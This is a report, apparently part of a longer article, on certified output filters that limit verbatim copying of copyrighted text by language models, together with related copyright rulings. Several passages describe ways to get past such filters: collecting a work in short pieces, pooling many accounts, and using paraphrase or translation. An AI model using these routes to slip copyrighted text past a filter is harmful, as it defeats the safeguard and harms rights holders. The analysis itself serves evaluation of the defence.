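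This requires a record of which passages from each work each user has received. An exact index could supply that record, but BloomScrub's Bloom filter couldn't.

The operator must also choose the shortest match to count. If the filter counted only matches of 25 characters or more, a user could collect the article in 209 pieces of 24 characters. If it counted matches of 10 characters, nearly all ordinary English would match something on a long list, and a match wouldn't identify which work, if any, the phrase came from. A total can therefore stop a user from collecting sentences, but not from collecting a few words at a time.

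Giving each account its own allowance causes further problems. A user with ten accounts has ten allowances, and ten friends can pool theirs. The operator could link accounts by payment card or phone number, but some people would get around this, and everyone would have to hand over more personal data. Thousands of people at a school or company may share one account, and so one allowance, and they would get refusals because of passages that others had received.

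The record would also be a history of what each person has read. The operator would have to keep it for as long as the limit applied, even if the user deleted the conversations, because deleting the record would restore the full allowance. If allowances were renewed every year, the system would limit only how fast a user could copy.

Users would get more refusals, often for answers that were harmless on their own. A student writing about a novel might use up 500 characters in ten short quotations. Refusals can also reveal what is on the protected list.

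### Google Books

Google limited accumulation in Google Books, its searchable collection of scanned books, without giving each user an allowance. Authors sued over the service, and a federal appeals court found it to be fair use. The Second Circuit's *Authors Guild v. Google, Inc* (2015) describes how Google restricted the excerpts, called snippets:

- Google divides each page into eight fixed strips. On a page of 24 lines, a snippet is three lines.
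- A search within a book shows at most three snippets, and no more than one from any page.
- The same search always shows the same snippets, on every computer.
- Google permanently blocks one snippet on each page and one whole page in ten.
- It shows no snippets from dictionaries, cookbooks or books of short poems, where a single snippet might be all that the reader needs.

A three-line snippet of a book has roughly 200 characters, about four times what a 50-character limit would allow. But a user can't obtain the blocked parts, about 22 percent of each book, by searching more often or from more accounts. According to the trial judge in *The Authors Guild, Inc. v. Google Inc.*, Chin (2013), even someone who searched for one phrase after another from a printed copy would be missing a snippet from every page and a tenth of the pages entirely.

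The remaining 78 percent is a hard limit on what all users together can collect. People actually recovered much less. Researchers working for the plaintiffs' lawyers searched the plaintiffs' books for weeks and never reached 16 percent of any book. That is a measured result, and a more persistent searcher might have found more.

The Second Circuit considered it important that these fragments were scattered. The court wrote that all the words of a book, arranged alphabetically, would be a poor substitute for the book, while a coherent block of 16 percent "would raise a very different question". This suggests that a cumulative limit should depend more on connected passages than on the total number of characters. Vyas and colleagues suggest something similar for long outputs. In their example, ten pages may include 100 words of a protected work if the words are spread out, but not if they all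 fall within a 200-word stretch.

The court also reasoned that buying a book costs little compared with the labour of collecting snippets. That labour protects works less well against copying through a chatbot, because a program can send 103 requests in minutes and ask for the pieces in order.

In a lawsuit by authors against Anthropic, the Northern District of California's *Order on Fair Use* (2025) compares the filtering software around Claude to Google's limits on the snippets that "any one user" could see. But the authors hadn't alleged that any infringing text reached users, so the court didn't have to consider what someone could collect over many answers.

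A copying filter could use permanent blocks like Google's by choosing some passages in each work and applying a much lower limit to them, such as 25 characters. Users, even working together, could then collect those passages only in pieces shorter than 25 characters, and the operator wouldn't need a record of what anyone had read. But the filter would block common phrases and long names more often, and because a single hit would block an answer, the index would need a much lower false-alarm rate.

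## What copying gets past a filter that keeps its promise?

Even in a single answer, a limit on the longest quote leaves room for a lot of copying. Suppose the lamplighter novel is on the protected list, the threshold is 50 characters, and the familiar sentence has another one after it:

> The lamplighter climbed the harbour stairs and counted every window still alight. The last of them was his own, and a stranger stood behind the glass.

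After normalisation the passage is 147 characters long. The filter would release all five of these answers:

| Kind of copying | Example | Longest match with the passage, in characters |
|---|---|---|
| Many short quotes | The lamplighter "climbed the harbour stairs", "counted every window" and found that "the last of them was his own", with "a stranger" standing "behind the glass". | 43 |
| Near-verbatim text | The lamplighter climbed the harbour steps and counted each window still alight. The last one was his own, and a stranger sat behind the glass. | 38 |
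| Close paraphrase | At the top of the quay steps the lamplighter tallied the rooms where a lamp still burned. The final one belonged to him, and through the pane he saw somebody he did not know. | 16 |
| Translation | L'allumeur de réverbères monta l'escalier du port et compta chaque fenêtre encore éclairée. La dernière était la sienne, et un inconnu se tenait derrière la vitre. | 4 |
| Copied plot or structure | A night porter walks the length of the hospital and notes each ward with a light on. The last light is in his own office, where someone he has never met is sitting at the desk. | 10 |

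The last three answers share no 25-character window with the passage, so the filter has nothing to measure. It would catch the French version only if a published French translation were on the list and the model recited that translation.

### Many short quotes

The certificate limits the length of the longest quote but not the total amount of quoted text. In principle, an answer could alternate 49 copied characters with one changed character, and 98 percent of it would be copied.

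Besides the longest quote, Zhang and colleagues measured the total copying in each answer by adding up the word sequences it shared with the article's real continuation, which was 200 tokens long, or roughly 150 words. Without protection, the largest total was 157 words for the New York Times and 117 for CNN and the Daily Mail. BloomScrub reduced these totals to 63 and 84. Turning on the refusal step didn't change them, so answers with that much copied text passed the check. No run was longer than 10 or 11 words, so the 63 words must have come in at least seven pieces and the 84 in at least eight.

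These are the worst cases in each collection, and some of the shared words are probably names or phrases that any report of the event would contain. Still, the length of the longest quote is a poor guide to the total number of shared words. On the CNN and Daily Mail articles, MemFree's longest match was more than three times as long as BloomScrub's, but its largest total, 88 words, was almost the same.

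An operator could also certify a limit on the total length of the quotes in each answer. The filter would add up all quotes of at least 30 characters and reject the answer if the total exceeded, say, 60. The limit would not cover shorter quotes, but a single false alarm wouldn't count either, because it looks like a 25-character quote. As with the longest quote, index errors could only raise the total. The first answer in the table would fail because its quotes of 43 and 31 characters add up to 74.

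### Does rewriting remove the copying?

Because BloomScrub's rewriting model has to keep the meaning of the draft, rewriting a memorised article should produce the same article in different words.

An example from Zhang and colleagues shows this. The draft is about Ali Hassan al-Majid, the Iraqi official known as "Chemical Ali". After one rewrite, it still contained a 68-character quote about a poison gas attack. The second rewrite removed the quote by dropping the whole sentence. Otherwise it kept the same events in the same order, from the campaign against Iraqi Kurds to the arrest, the trials and the execution. The rewriting model also introduced a mistake by turning a garbled reference to his nickname into the claim that he was a "chemical engineer".

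New wording may be enough for a news report, where copyright protection is thin. But a model that rewrites a novel sentence by sentence keeps the scenes and characters that the author invented, so much of the copying remains.

BloomScrub's answers were many more character edits away from the real articles than MemFree's, which is good evidence that BloomScrub doesn't just swap a few words. Zhang and colleagues suggest that flagging patchworks of short quotes helps because it gives the model more to change. But the number of edits, called the edit distance, doesn't show whether an answer is new writing or close paraphrase, since replacing every word with a synonym also makes it large. Their combined similarity score includes a measure of similarity in meaning, but they don't report that measure separately.

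They acknowledge the limitation, writing that non-literal copying "remains an open challenge" and that certifying a limit on it is an unsolved problem.

### How likely near-verbatim copies are

Ippolito and colleagues showed in 2022 that a filter that blocks every verbatim match can still let through altered versions of memorised text. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, measured how likely models are to produce such versions.

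The probability of an exact copy is the product of its token probabilities. For near-verbatim copies, a researcher has to add up the probabilities of all versions within a certain number of edits, where an edit replaces, inserts or deletes one token. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, a 50-token passage has more than a trillion versions with at most two replaced tokens. Estimating the total by sampling also takes a lot of computation, because a reliable estimate of a probability of one in a thousand requires about 100,000 samples.

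Cooper and colleagues instead search for the most probable versions:

1. Prompt the model with the text before the passage and list the 40 likeliest next tokens.
2. Keep the 20 most probable beginnings and extend each with its own 40 likeliest next tokens.
3. Repeat until the continuations are as long as the passage, and keep all 800 from the last step.
4. Add up the probabilities of those that are within the allowed number of edits.

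The search computes the exact probability of each version it finds but may miss some versions, so the sum is a proved lower bound on the risk. It takes about as much computation as drawing 20 samples. When a model has memorised a passage, the search tends to find most of the risk. For a 50-token continuation to have a probability of at least one in a thousand, its tokens must average about 87 percent, and a continuation with such high token probabilities rarely drops out of the top 20.

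One test used Llama 1 13B and a sentence from *The Great Gatsby* about Tom and Daisy's carelessness. Given the first part of the sentence, the model completed it exactly with a probability of 0.14. Allowing one edit raised the probability to at least 0.47, and allowing five raised it to at least 0.72. The most likely continuation differed slightly from the original, so a test that checked only that continuation for an exact match would have found no memorisation.

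This case is less worrying for a filter like BloomScrub than it looks from the numbers. The ten most likely versions differ from the original only in minor details of punctuation, which BloomScrub removes before comparing texts, so it would catch all ten if the novel were on the list.

Other near-verbatim versions had changes in spelling or syntax. Llama 2 70B had less than a one-in-a-thousand chance of reproducing each of 1,606 sequences from *The Great Gatsby* exactly, but at least that chance of reproducing each with up to five edits. For OLMo 2 32B, allowing up to five edits raised the share of Wikipedia sequences that met that threshold from 1.42 to 2.57 percent.

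An exact filter still catches many of these. Fifty tokens are about 220 characters, and breaking a passage of that length into pieces shorter than 50 characters takes at least four edits. The filter therefore catches nearly any version with three edits or fewer, wherever they are. A version with four or five gets through only if the edits are spread fairly evenly.

In *Extractable Memorization from First Principles*, Cooper and colleagues compared the near-verbatim and exact measures over a whole book. The near-verbatim measure covered more of the book at higher probabilities, but at very low ones the exact measure found text that the near-verbatim search had missed. The search is therefore most useful for passages that a model reproduces readily.

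Newer models differ widely in how much text they reuse. *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?* (2026) compared models' imitations with the authors' own writing, using an overlap score from 0 to 1. Different texts by the same human author scored 0.33 on average, while Gemini 3 Pro's imitations scored at least 0.90, even with an instruction not to copy. The same instruction reduced exact sentence matches from 13 to 1 for GPT 5.2 Pro and from 38 to 2 for Grok 4.1.

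### Copied events and characters

Chen, Asai and colleagues (2024) tested whether models also copy a novel's events and characters in *CopyBench*. They chose 118 novels with published study guides and had GPT-4 list about 20 key events from each guide's summary. They gave models the opening of a story based on one of those events and asked them to continue it as an original story. A smaller model checked which of the other events appeared. A story counted as copying events if it included more than five of them, and as copying characters if it used more than three of the novel's characters that the prompt hadn't named.

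In a separate test, models continued passages from 16 novels. An answer counted as a copy if it almost exactly matched the novel's next 50 words. The table gives the share of answers that counted as copies.

| Model | Text | Events | Characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.2% | 2.3% | 4.5% |
| Llama 3 70B | 10.5% | 6.9% | 15.6% |
| Llama 3 70B with MemFree | 0.6% | 7.2% | 15.5% |
| Llama 3 70B Instruct | 0.2% | 1.2% | 4.2% |
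| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2.0% | 1.5% | 1.4% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.4% | 3.4% | 4.5% |

MemFree removed nearly all copied text but had almost no effect on the copying of events and characters. Zhang and colleagues tested BloomScrub only on news, so its effect on fiction is unknown. BloomScrub would probably also leave most events in place, because its rewriting model has to keep the meaning of the text.

Training Llama 3 70B to follow instructions reduced all three kinds of copying. The same training cut Mixtral 8x7B's rate of text copying from 1.0 to 0.1 percent but raised its rate of event copying from 1.3 to 2.0 percent. GPT-4 Turbo also copied less text but more events than GPT-3.5 Turbo. A drop in verbatim copying therefore doesn't show that a model has become more original.

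These models are now old, and the more recent evidence on plots is less systematic. When Ahmed and colleagues tried to extract books from four commercial models, they noticed that text that didn't count as extraction often repeated plot elements, themes and character names. In GPT-4.1's version of a scene from *A Game of Thrones*, a tall, gaunt figure as pale as bone comes out of the trees, much as in the novel. The longest passage the two share word for word is "A shadow emerged from the", about half of a 50-character limit. Ahmed and colleagues didn't measure how often this happened.

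### Looser normalisation

The simplest way to make the certificate cover more copying is to ignore more differences between texts. The proof requires only that the software normalises the protected list and the answers in the same way. For any fixed rule g that simplifies text, the filter can therefore guarantee that no run of τ or more characters in g(answer) occurs in g(protected list).

A useful rule would convert British and American spellings to a single form. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) compares Llama 3.1 70B's copy of the first Harry Potter book with the British edition. The texts matched 99.2 percent, and most differences were in formatting or came from the model's American spelling. With so few differences, a filter would catch most of the book without this rule, but the rule would also protect short passages containing several words that are spelled differently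 in British and American English.

A rule could also treat some synonyms as the same word. If it merged "stairs" with "steps" and "every" with "each", the longest match in the near-verbatim answer above would rise from 38 characters to 89, and the filter would reject the answer.

Each merger also makes more unrelated sentences look alike. Nobody has measured this effect for BloomScrub, but it could be large, because the filter already finds many chance matches in ordinary English.

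Rules that delete words have a different drawback. If the software drops "the" and "of", a 60-character quote might shrink to 45 and pass. The operator should therefore run the original filter alongside the looser one, so that both limits hold.

The proof fails if the filter relies on a model to determine how to treat a word. For example, a language model that infers meaning from context might label "still" as "even now" in the novel but "motionless" in an answer that quotes it, and the filter would miss the match.

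### Matching within an edit distance

Software can compute edit distances exactly, so a filter can also certify a limit on near-verbatim copying. For example, it could guarantee that no answer contains text within three character edits of any 100-character passage on the list.

Storing every variant in a Bloom filter is impossible, since even two replaced tokens allow more than a trillion. But the filter can find every candidate without storing variants. Divide the 100-character passage into four blocks of 25. Three edits can damage at most three blocks, so at least one block appears in the answer unchanged. In general, a passage of L characters with at most e edits is certain to contain an unchanged block of n characters if

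L ≥ (e + 1) × n.

BloomScrub's 25-character windows would therefore flag every candidate. The software would then need an exact index to compare the answer with the text around the matching block in each listed work.

The search becomes much slower as the number of allowed edits rises. The near-verbatim answer in the table differs from the 147-character passage by 16 character edits. To find every copy with that many edits, the filter would have to search for matching blocks of only eight characters. Nearly all ordinary English would match something at that length, so the filter would have to compare almost every answer with a large part of the list.

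False alarms depend mainly on the length of the passage. As a control, Cooper and colleagues tested OLMo 2 on Wikipedia passages written after its training data ended. The model almost never came within five token edits of the real 50-token continuation, so near-matches of that length rarely happen by chance. But many names and stock expressions differ by only a word or two. A filter could therefore count a paragraph as copied despite several edits and raise few false alarms, but it could allow hardly any edits in a short phrase.

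No step in this method relies on a learned model, so the proof remains complete. But edit distance is of little use against paraphrase, because any limit loose enough to catch the paraphrase in the table would also catch a lot of unrelated text.

### Similarity of meaning

Software has to compare meanings to detect paraphrases, translations and copied plots. A common method uses a trained model to turn each passage into numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar numbers. A filter could compare every answer with every listed passage and guarantee that it releases nothing with a similarity score above a set limit.

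That guarantee covers the score, which comes from a learned classifier. Nobody can prove that every paraphrase of the lamplighter passage would score above the limit, so the classifier can score a copy too low and the filter will then miss it.

Chen and colleagues compared CopyBench's event detector with human annotators, which gives an idea of how often such classifiers err. About 32 percent of the events the detector reported weren't in the story, and it missed 13 percent of those that were. Suppose a story copies exactly six events, the smallest number that counts as copying, and the detector finds each one independently with a probability of 0.87. It would find all six only 43 percent of the time. False detections could bring the count up to six, but they would also flag stories that copied fewer events.

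*ISACL* (2025) describes a detector that predicts from a model's internal state whether the model is about to copy. The detector was less accurate for paraphrased copying than for literal copying, even though its paraphrase training examples came only from the top and bottom 30 percent of overlap scores.

Even a filter that measured meaning perfectly would cause false alarms, because two texts can mean the same thing without either copying the other. Two reporters who cover the same ferry accident will write articles with nearly the same content, so a limit strict enough to stop paraphrases of one article would also stop the other reporter's independent account. In fiction, such a limit could block original stories that use the conventions of their genre.

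An operator can calibrate the similarity limit on examples that people have judged, but this calibration limits only the average rate of copying. The exact filter is still necessary because a low similarity score doesn't rule out verbatim copying. Without the instruction not to copy, GPT 5.2 Pro's imitations had an average overlap score of 0.29, which is lower than the score for texts by the same human author. Yet those imitations included the 13 exact sentence matches.

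## What weight does a certificate carry in copyright law?

A certified limit doesn't protect an operator from liability, because neither American nor European law sets a length below which copying is always allowed. The certificate could still help in court as evidence of what users were able to receive. It is no defense against a claim that the model itself is an unlawful copy, and a German court has upheld one.

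### No length is safe by rule

According to the U.S. Copyright Office's *More Information on Fair Use*, no formula lets people use a set percentage of a work or number of words without permission. Courts weigh the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, the amount and importance of the portion used, and the effect on the market for the original. Even a small excerpt can be unfair if it is the "heart" of the work.

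Some publishers nevertheless have house rules, such as allowing any quotation of up to 250 words. The University of Minnesota Libraries' *Using existing works* warns that such rules can be wrong, since 250 words may be too much of a very short work, while a longer excerpt from a long work may be fair.

The best-known American example is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Harper & Row v. Nation Enterprises* (1985). *Time* magazine had agreed to pay $25,000 to print 7,500 words from former President Gerald Ford's unpublished memoirs. *The Nation* obtained the manuscript and published a 2,250-word article first, and *Time* cancelled. According to a case summary by the U.S. Copyright Office, the article directly quoted 300 to 400 words or more. The manuscript was nearly 200,000 words long, according to a court opinion published by vLex, so 300 words were about 0.15 percent of it. The Supreme Court still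 rejected the fair-use defence. A filter with a 50-character limit would allow an answer containing 300 words of the memoir in 38 separate pieces.

European law can protect even shorter passages. Infopaq, a Danish media-monitoring company, scanned newspapers for its clients' keywords. It stored and printed each keyword with the five words on either side, 11 words in all. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2009 that copying 11 consecutive words can be reproduction "in part" if they express the author's own intellectual creation, and left the Danish courts to decide whether these extracts did. According to Wolters Kluwer's *Denmark*, the Danish Supreme Court later held that extracts of 11 words or fewer can be protected works and that Infopaq's use of them infringed copyright.

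A sample extract in the judgment, about the expected sale of a telecommunications group, is 85 characters long in English. A filter with a 50-character limit would block it, while one with a limit of 100 or 150 would release it. The Court of Justice was also concerned that many extracts from one article could together reconstruct long passages. A user who collected an article in 49-character pieces would raise the same concern.

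The table converts these lengths at six characters per word, including the space.

| Passage | Words | Characters |
|---|---|---|
| Strict filter limit | 8 | 50 |
| Infopaq extract | 11 | 66 |
| Looser filter limit | 17 | 100 |
| GitHub Copilot's approximate limit | 25 | 150 |
| Usual minimum as evidence of memorisation | 37 | 220 |
| Quotes in *The Nation*, in total | at least 300 | 1,800 |

Only the strict limit is shorter than an Infopaq extract, and the ruling doesn't make shorter quotes safe, because the Court of Justice wrote that even parts of sentences may qualify for protection.

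### Lawful quotes blocked, infringing copies released

American courts decide infringement by asking whether two works are substantially similar in their protected parts, not by measuring the longest match. Haviv and colleagues describe how a court first sets aside facts, ideas and other unprotected material, then compares what is left.

Courts make this comparison differently in different regions, as Mark Lemley and A. Feder Cooper explain in *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models*. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, combines an objective comparison with the response of an ordinary observer. The Second Circuit, which covers New York, asks whether the defendant took too much of what pleases a lay audience. A reworded chapter could infringe under either test without a single 50-character match.

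A filter also blocks text that is legal to copy. Lemley and Cooper note that models often memorise the standard copyright notice printed in the front of books. Reproducing that notice wouldn't infringe copyright, but a filter with those books on its list would block it as a forbidden quote.

Critics' quotations may be lawful too, as fair use in the United States or under the EU's exception for criticism and review. A quotation that the filter rewords is useless to the critic, and misleading if the answer still presents it as the author's words.

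American law excuses trivial copying, which lawyers call *de minimis*, but Lemley and Cooper cite a study of such cases that found the argument usually fails. A 50-character limit therefore may not keep every quote within that exception.

### What courts have made of output filters

The Northern District of California's June 2025 order in *Bartz v. Anthropic* is the most prominent American ruling to mention an output filter. The judge assumed that Anthropic's models had memorised the plaintiffs' books and could reproduce them, but still held that training on the books was fair use. Users could access the models only through software that filtered prompts and answers, and the plaintiffs didn't allege that any infringing text had reached users.

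According to the U.S. Copyright Office's summary of the order, *Bartz v. Anthropic PBC*, the absence of copied outputs counted in Anthropic's favour under three of the four fair-use factors. It supported the finding that training had a new purpose. It made copying whole books more acceptable, because the public never saw the copies. It also meant that no outputs harmed the market for the originals. The law firm Ropes & Gray's commentary *From Books to Bots* (2025) therefore advises developers to filter and monitor outputs.

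However, the plaintiffs didn't dispute that the filter worked, so the judge had no reason to examine its match length or error rate. A certificate would have added little to Anthropic's defence. It would matter more if the two sides disagreed about what users could obtain. The judge wrote that the plaintiffs "would have a different case" if infringing outputs had reached users.

The order leaves open whether Anthropic could lawfully copy books to build the filter, because neither side raised the question. The question matters for a certificate because someone has to process the complete text of every work on the protected list. The same judge held that Anthropic had no right to keep pirated books in a permanent library, so an operator that built its list from a pirate library could face a claim over the list itself. A publisher could avoid this problem by supplying an index of its own works.

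Plaintiffs who complain about a model's outputs have to identify ones similar to their works. In a case against Uncharted Labs, which makes the music generator Udio, the plaintiffs claimed that its model's outputs infringed simply because the model had trained on their works. A federal court in New York dismissed that claim in May 2026. Lemley and Cooper contrast such claims with those that judges have allowed to proceed against OpenAI, in which the New York Times and others alleged that particular outputs were substantially similar to their works. A filter that blocks long quotes removes the outputs whose similarity is easiest to prove, but not the reworded ones.

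The next ruling in the news publishers' case against OpenAI may not address filters in much detail because, according to PayAuthors, the publishers' motion for a ruling without trial covers only training. In its response, OpenAI nevertheless cites its low measured rate of copying. It also argues that its case differs from that of Ross Intelligence, which trained a legal research tool on a competitor's material. The trial court rejected Ross's fair-use defence, and the Third Circuit, another federal appeals court, has since decided the case.

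### Copies inside the model

GEMA, the German society that collects royalties for songwriters, sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine authors. ChatGPT had reproduced large parts of the lyrics word for word in response to simple queries, according to Taylor Wessing's *Regional Court of Munich I* (2025). On 11 November 2025, the Munich court upheld GEMA's claims for an injunction, information and damages. It rejected only the claim that attributing altered lyrics to the authors had violated their personality rights.

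The Munich Regional Court found that lyrics had been reproduced both inside OpenAI's model and in its answers (Meese, 2025, *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA’s claim against OpenAI for unauthorised reproduction*). It held that the EU's copyright exception for text and data mining covered the preparation of the training data, but not the training itself.

In *GEMA v. OpenAI*, the Regional Court Munich I ordered OpenAI to stop reproducing the lyrics and to stop storing them on infrastructure in Germany. An output filter could help stop the reproduction, but to end the storage, OpenAI would have to remove the lyrics from the model, replace the model or move it out of Germany. According to Bird & Bird's *Landmark ruling of the Munich Regional Court (GEMA v OpenAI)*, the court accepted that removing training data from a finished model is difficult but still held providers responsible for preventing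 further infringement. The firm suggests filters, licensing and retraining as possible measures.

The ruling was still under appeal when Lemley and Cooper published their article in 2026. England's High Court had reached the opposite conclusion about the image generator Stable Diffusion in *Getty Images v. Stability AI* (2025), on different evidence. American courts have not yet decided whether a model can be a copy of a work it has memorised.

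Lemley and Cooper expect American courts to ask how easily someone can extract the work. On this test, Llama 3.1 70B contains a copy of the first Harry Potter book, which it reproduces from a short prompt, but not of Richard Kadrey's *Sandman Slim*, which was in its training data but which the researchers couldn't extract. A model probably wouldn't count as containing a copy of a book that it reproduces only once in thousands of attempts. Lemley has represented Anthropic, Meta and Stability AI in copyright cases, though he states that he had no clients as of July 2026.

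Even if a model contains a copy, a filter might help its operator. When courts decide whether copying is trivial, they consider how noticeable the copied work is. A film that briefly shows a painting in the background may not infringe, even if the whole painting is visible. Lemley and Cooper suggest that courts could treat a memorised book the same way if safeguards make it very hard to extract. They also cite a Ninth Circuit opinion under which stored material that nobody can access "might well not be infringing". No court has yet applied this reasoning to a model.

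A certificate would be good evidence for this argument because it covers every prompt. But it would show only that users can't get a long passage in one answer, and the plaintiff could reply that users can still collect the book in pieces. The argument also fails for downloadable models, which users can run without the filter.

Haviv and colleagues want courts to judge a model's outputs and not its weights. To show that information alone doesn't make a copy, they give the example of an encrypted PDF to which nobody has the key. It holds the same information as the readable file but is arguably not a copy. A filter doesn't make memorised text inaccessible in the same way, because the company that runs the model can turn the filter off.

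They also emphasise the role of the user, who chooses the prompt and may supply some of the text. In an earlier case about a television recording service, a court held that the subscribers made the copies, because they chose which programmes to record.

Lemley and Cooper reply that the prompt affects whether memorised text comes out, but training put it in the model. They are sympathetic to judging only outputs as a matter of policy, but doubt that current American law permits it, because courts have treated copies as infringing even when nobody used them. Operators should probably plan for this less favourable reading, particularly since the Munich court went further.

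### What a certificate could prove

In the United States, a company can directly infringe copyright without meaning to, so taking care doesn't excuse it. But taking care can affect the damages, which may be much higher if the infringement was wilful. A company that had certified a limit before the dispute began and tested its index regularly could argue that it took the risk seriously.

This would help less against an author whose book the operator had left off the list. The author's lawyers could point out that the operator had a working safeguard and chose not to apply it to the book.

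In the EU, developers can sign the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025), a voluntary way to show that they comply with the AI Act. Under its copyright chapter, they commit to "appropriate and proportionate" technical safeguards against outputs that reproduce protected training content in an infringing way, and to prohibiting infringing uses in their terms of service. The code sets no maximum quote length and doesn't require a proof, so a certified filter should be strong evidence of a safeguard against verbatim copying. But the commitment also applies to models that a developer supplies to other companies, and a filter on the developer's own chatbot wouldn't cover those. Copyright owners can still sue developers that have signed the code.

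A certificate would probably be most useful after a court has ordered a company not to output particular texts, as in Munich. The company would then know exactly which works to list and could set a very low limit for them. It would still need other measures against altered lyrics and other near-verbatim copies.

### What the filter's records could prove

A filter can also produce evidence against its operator. If its log recorded several blocked passages from one novel, each hundreds of words long, the novelist's lawyers could argue that the model contains a copy and that the company knew. They could probably obtain the log, since courts have ordered OpenAI to hand over chat logs and answer questions about Project Giraffe.

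Short matches would prove much less, as Cooper argues in a September 2026 critique of *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*. In that study, Liu and colleagues reported that fine-tuned models reproduced up to 85 to 90 percent of some books. Cooper wrote the critique after people involved in current or possible lawsuits asked about using the study as evidence.

The 85 to 90 percent figure counts every run of five or more words that matched the book, pooled from 100 outputs for each excerpt. The prompts contained detailed summaries of the excerpts, so some matches could have come from names and phrases in the prompts. In 24 of the 243 combinations of book and model, the study reported coverage of 20 to 51 percent, although no single output matched its own excerpt for more than 20 words. Cooper accepts that the study's longest passages, of up to about 460 words, are extraction. But the pooled fragments are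 scattered and possibly out of order, and nobody could put them together without the book. Cooper therefore rejects the study's suggestion that such output could replace the original, which would matter for fair use because it would affect the original's market.

A log of 50-character matches would be weak evidence for the same reasons. It would be informative only if it recorded the length of each match, the work it came from and whether the words were already in the prompt. BloomScrub couldn't log the work, because its index doesn't record which work a match came from.

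Storing the matched text in a log could also create a new copy, because the log might keep the passage for months. A draft that the filter discards after a few seconds probably isn't a copy under American law. According to Lemley and Cooper, the Second and Fourth Circuits have held that a few seconds of buffering is too brief to count, although the Ninth Circuit has taken a stricter view of copies in computer memory.

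The same distinction matters in the EU. In the *Infopaq* judgment, the Court of Justice held that a copy is transient only if software deletes it automatically once it has served its technical purpose. Passages stored in a log wouldn't meet that condition. An operator could reduce this risk by logging the length and source of each match but not its words.
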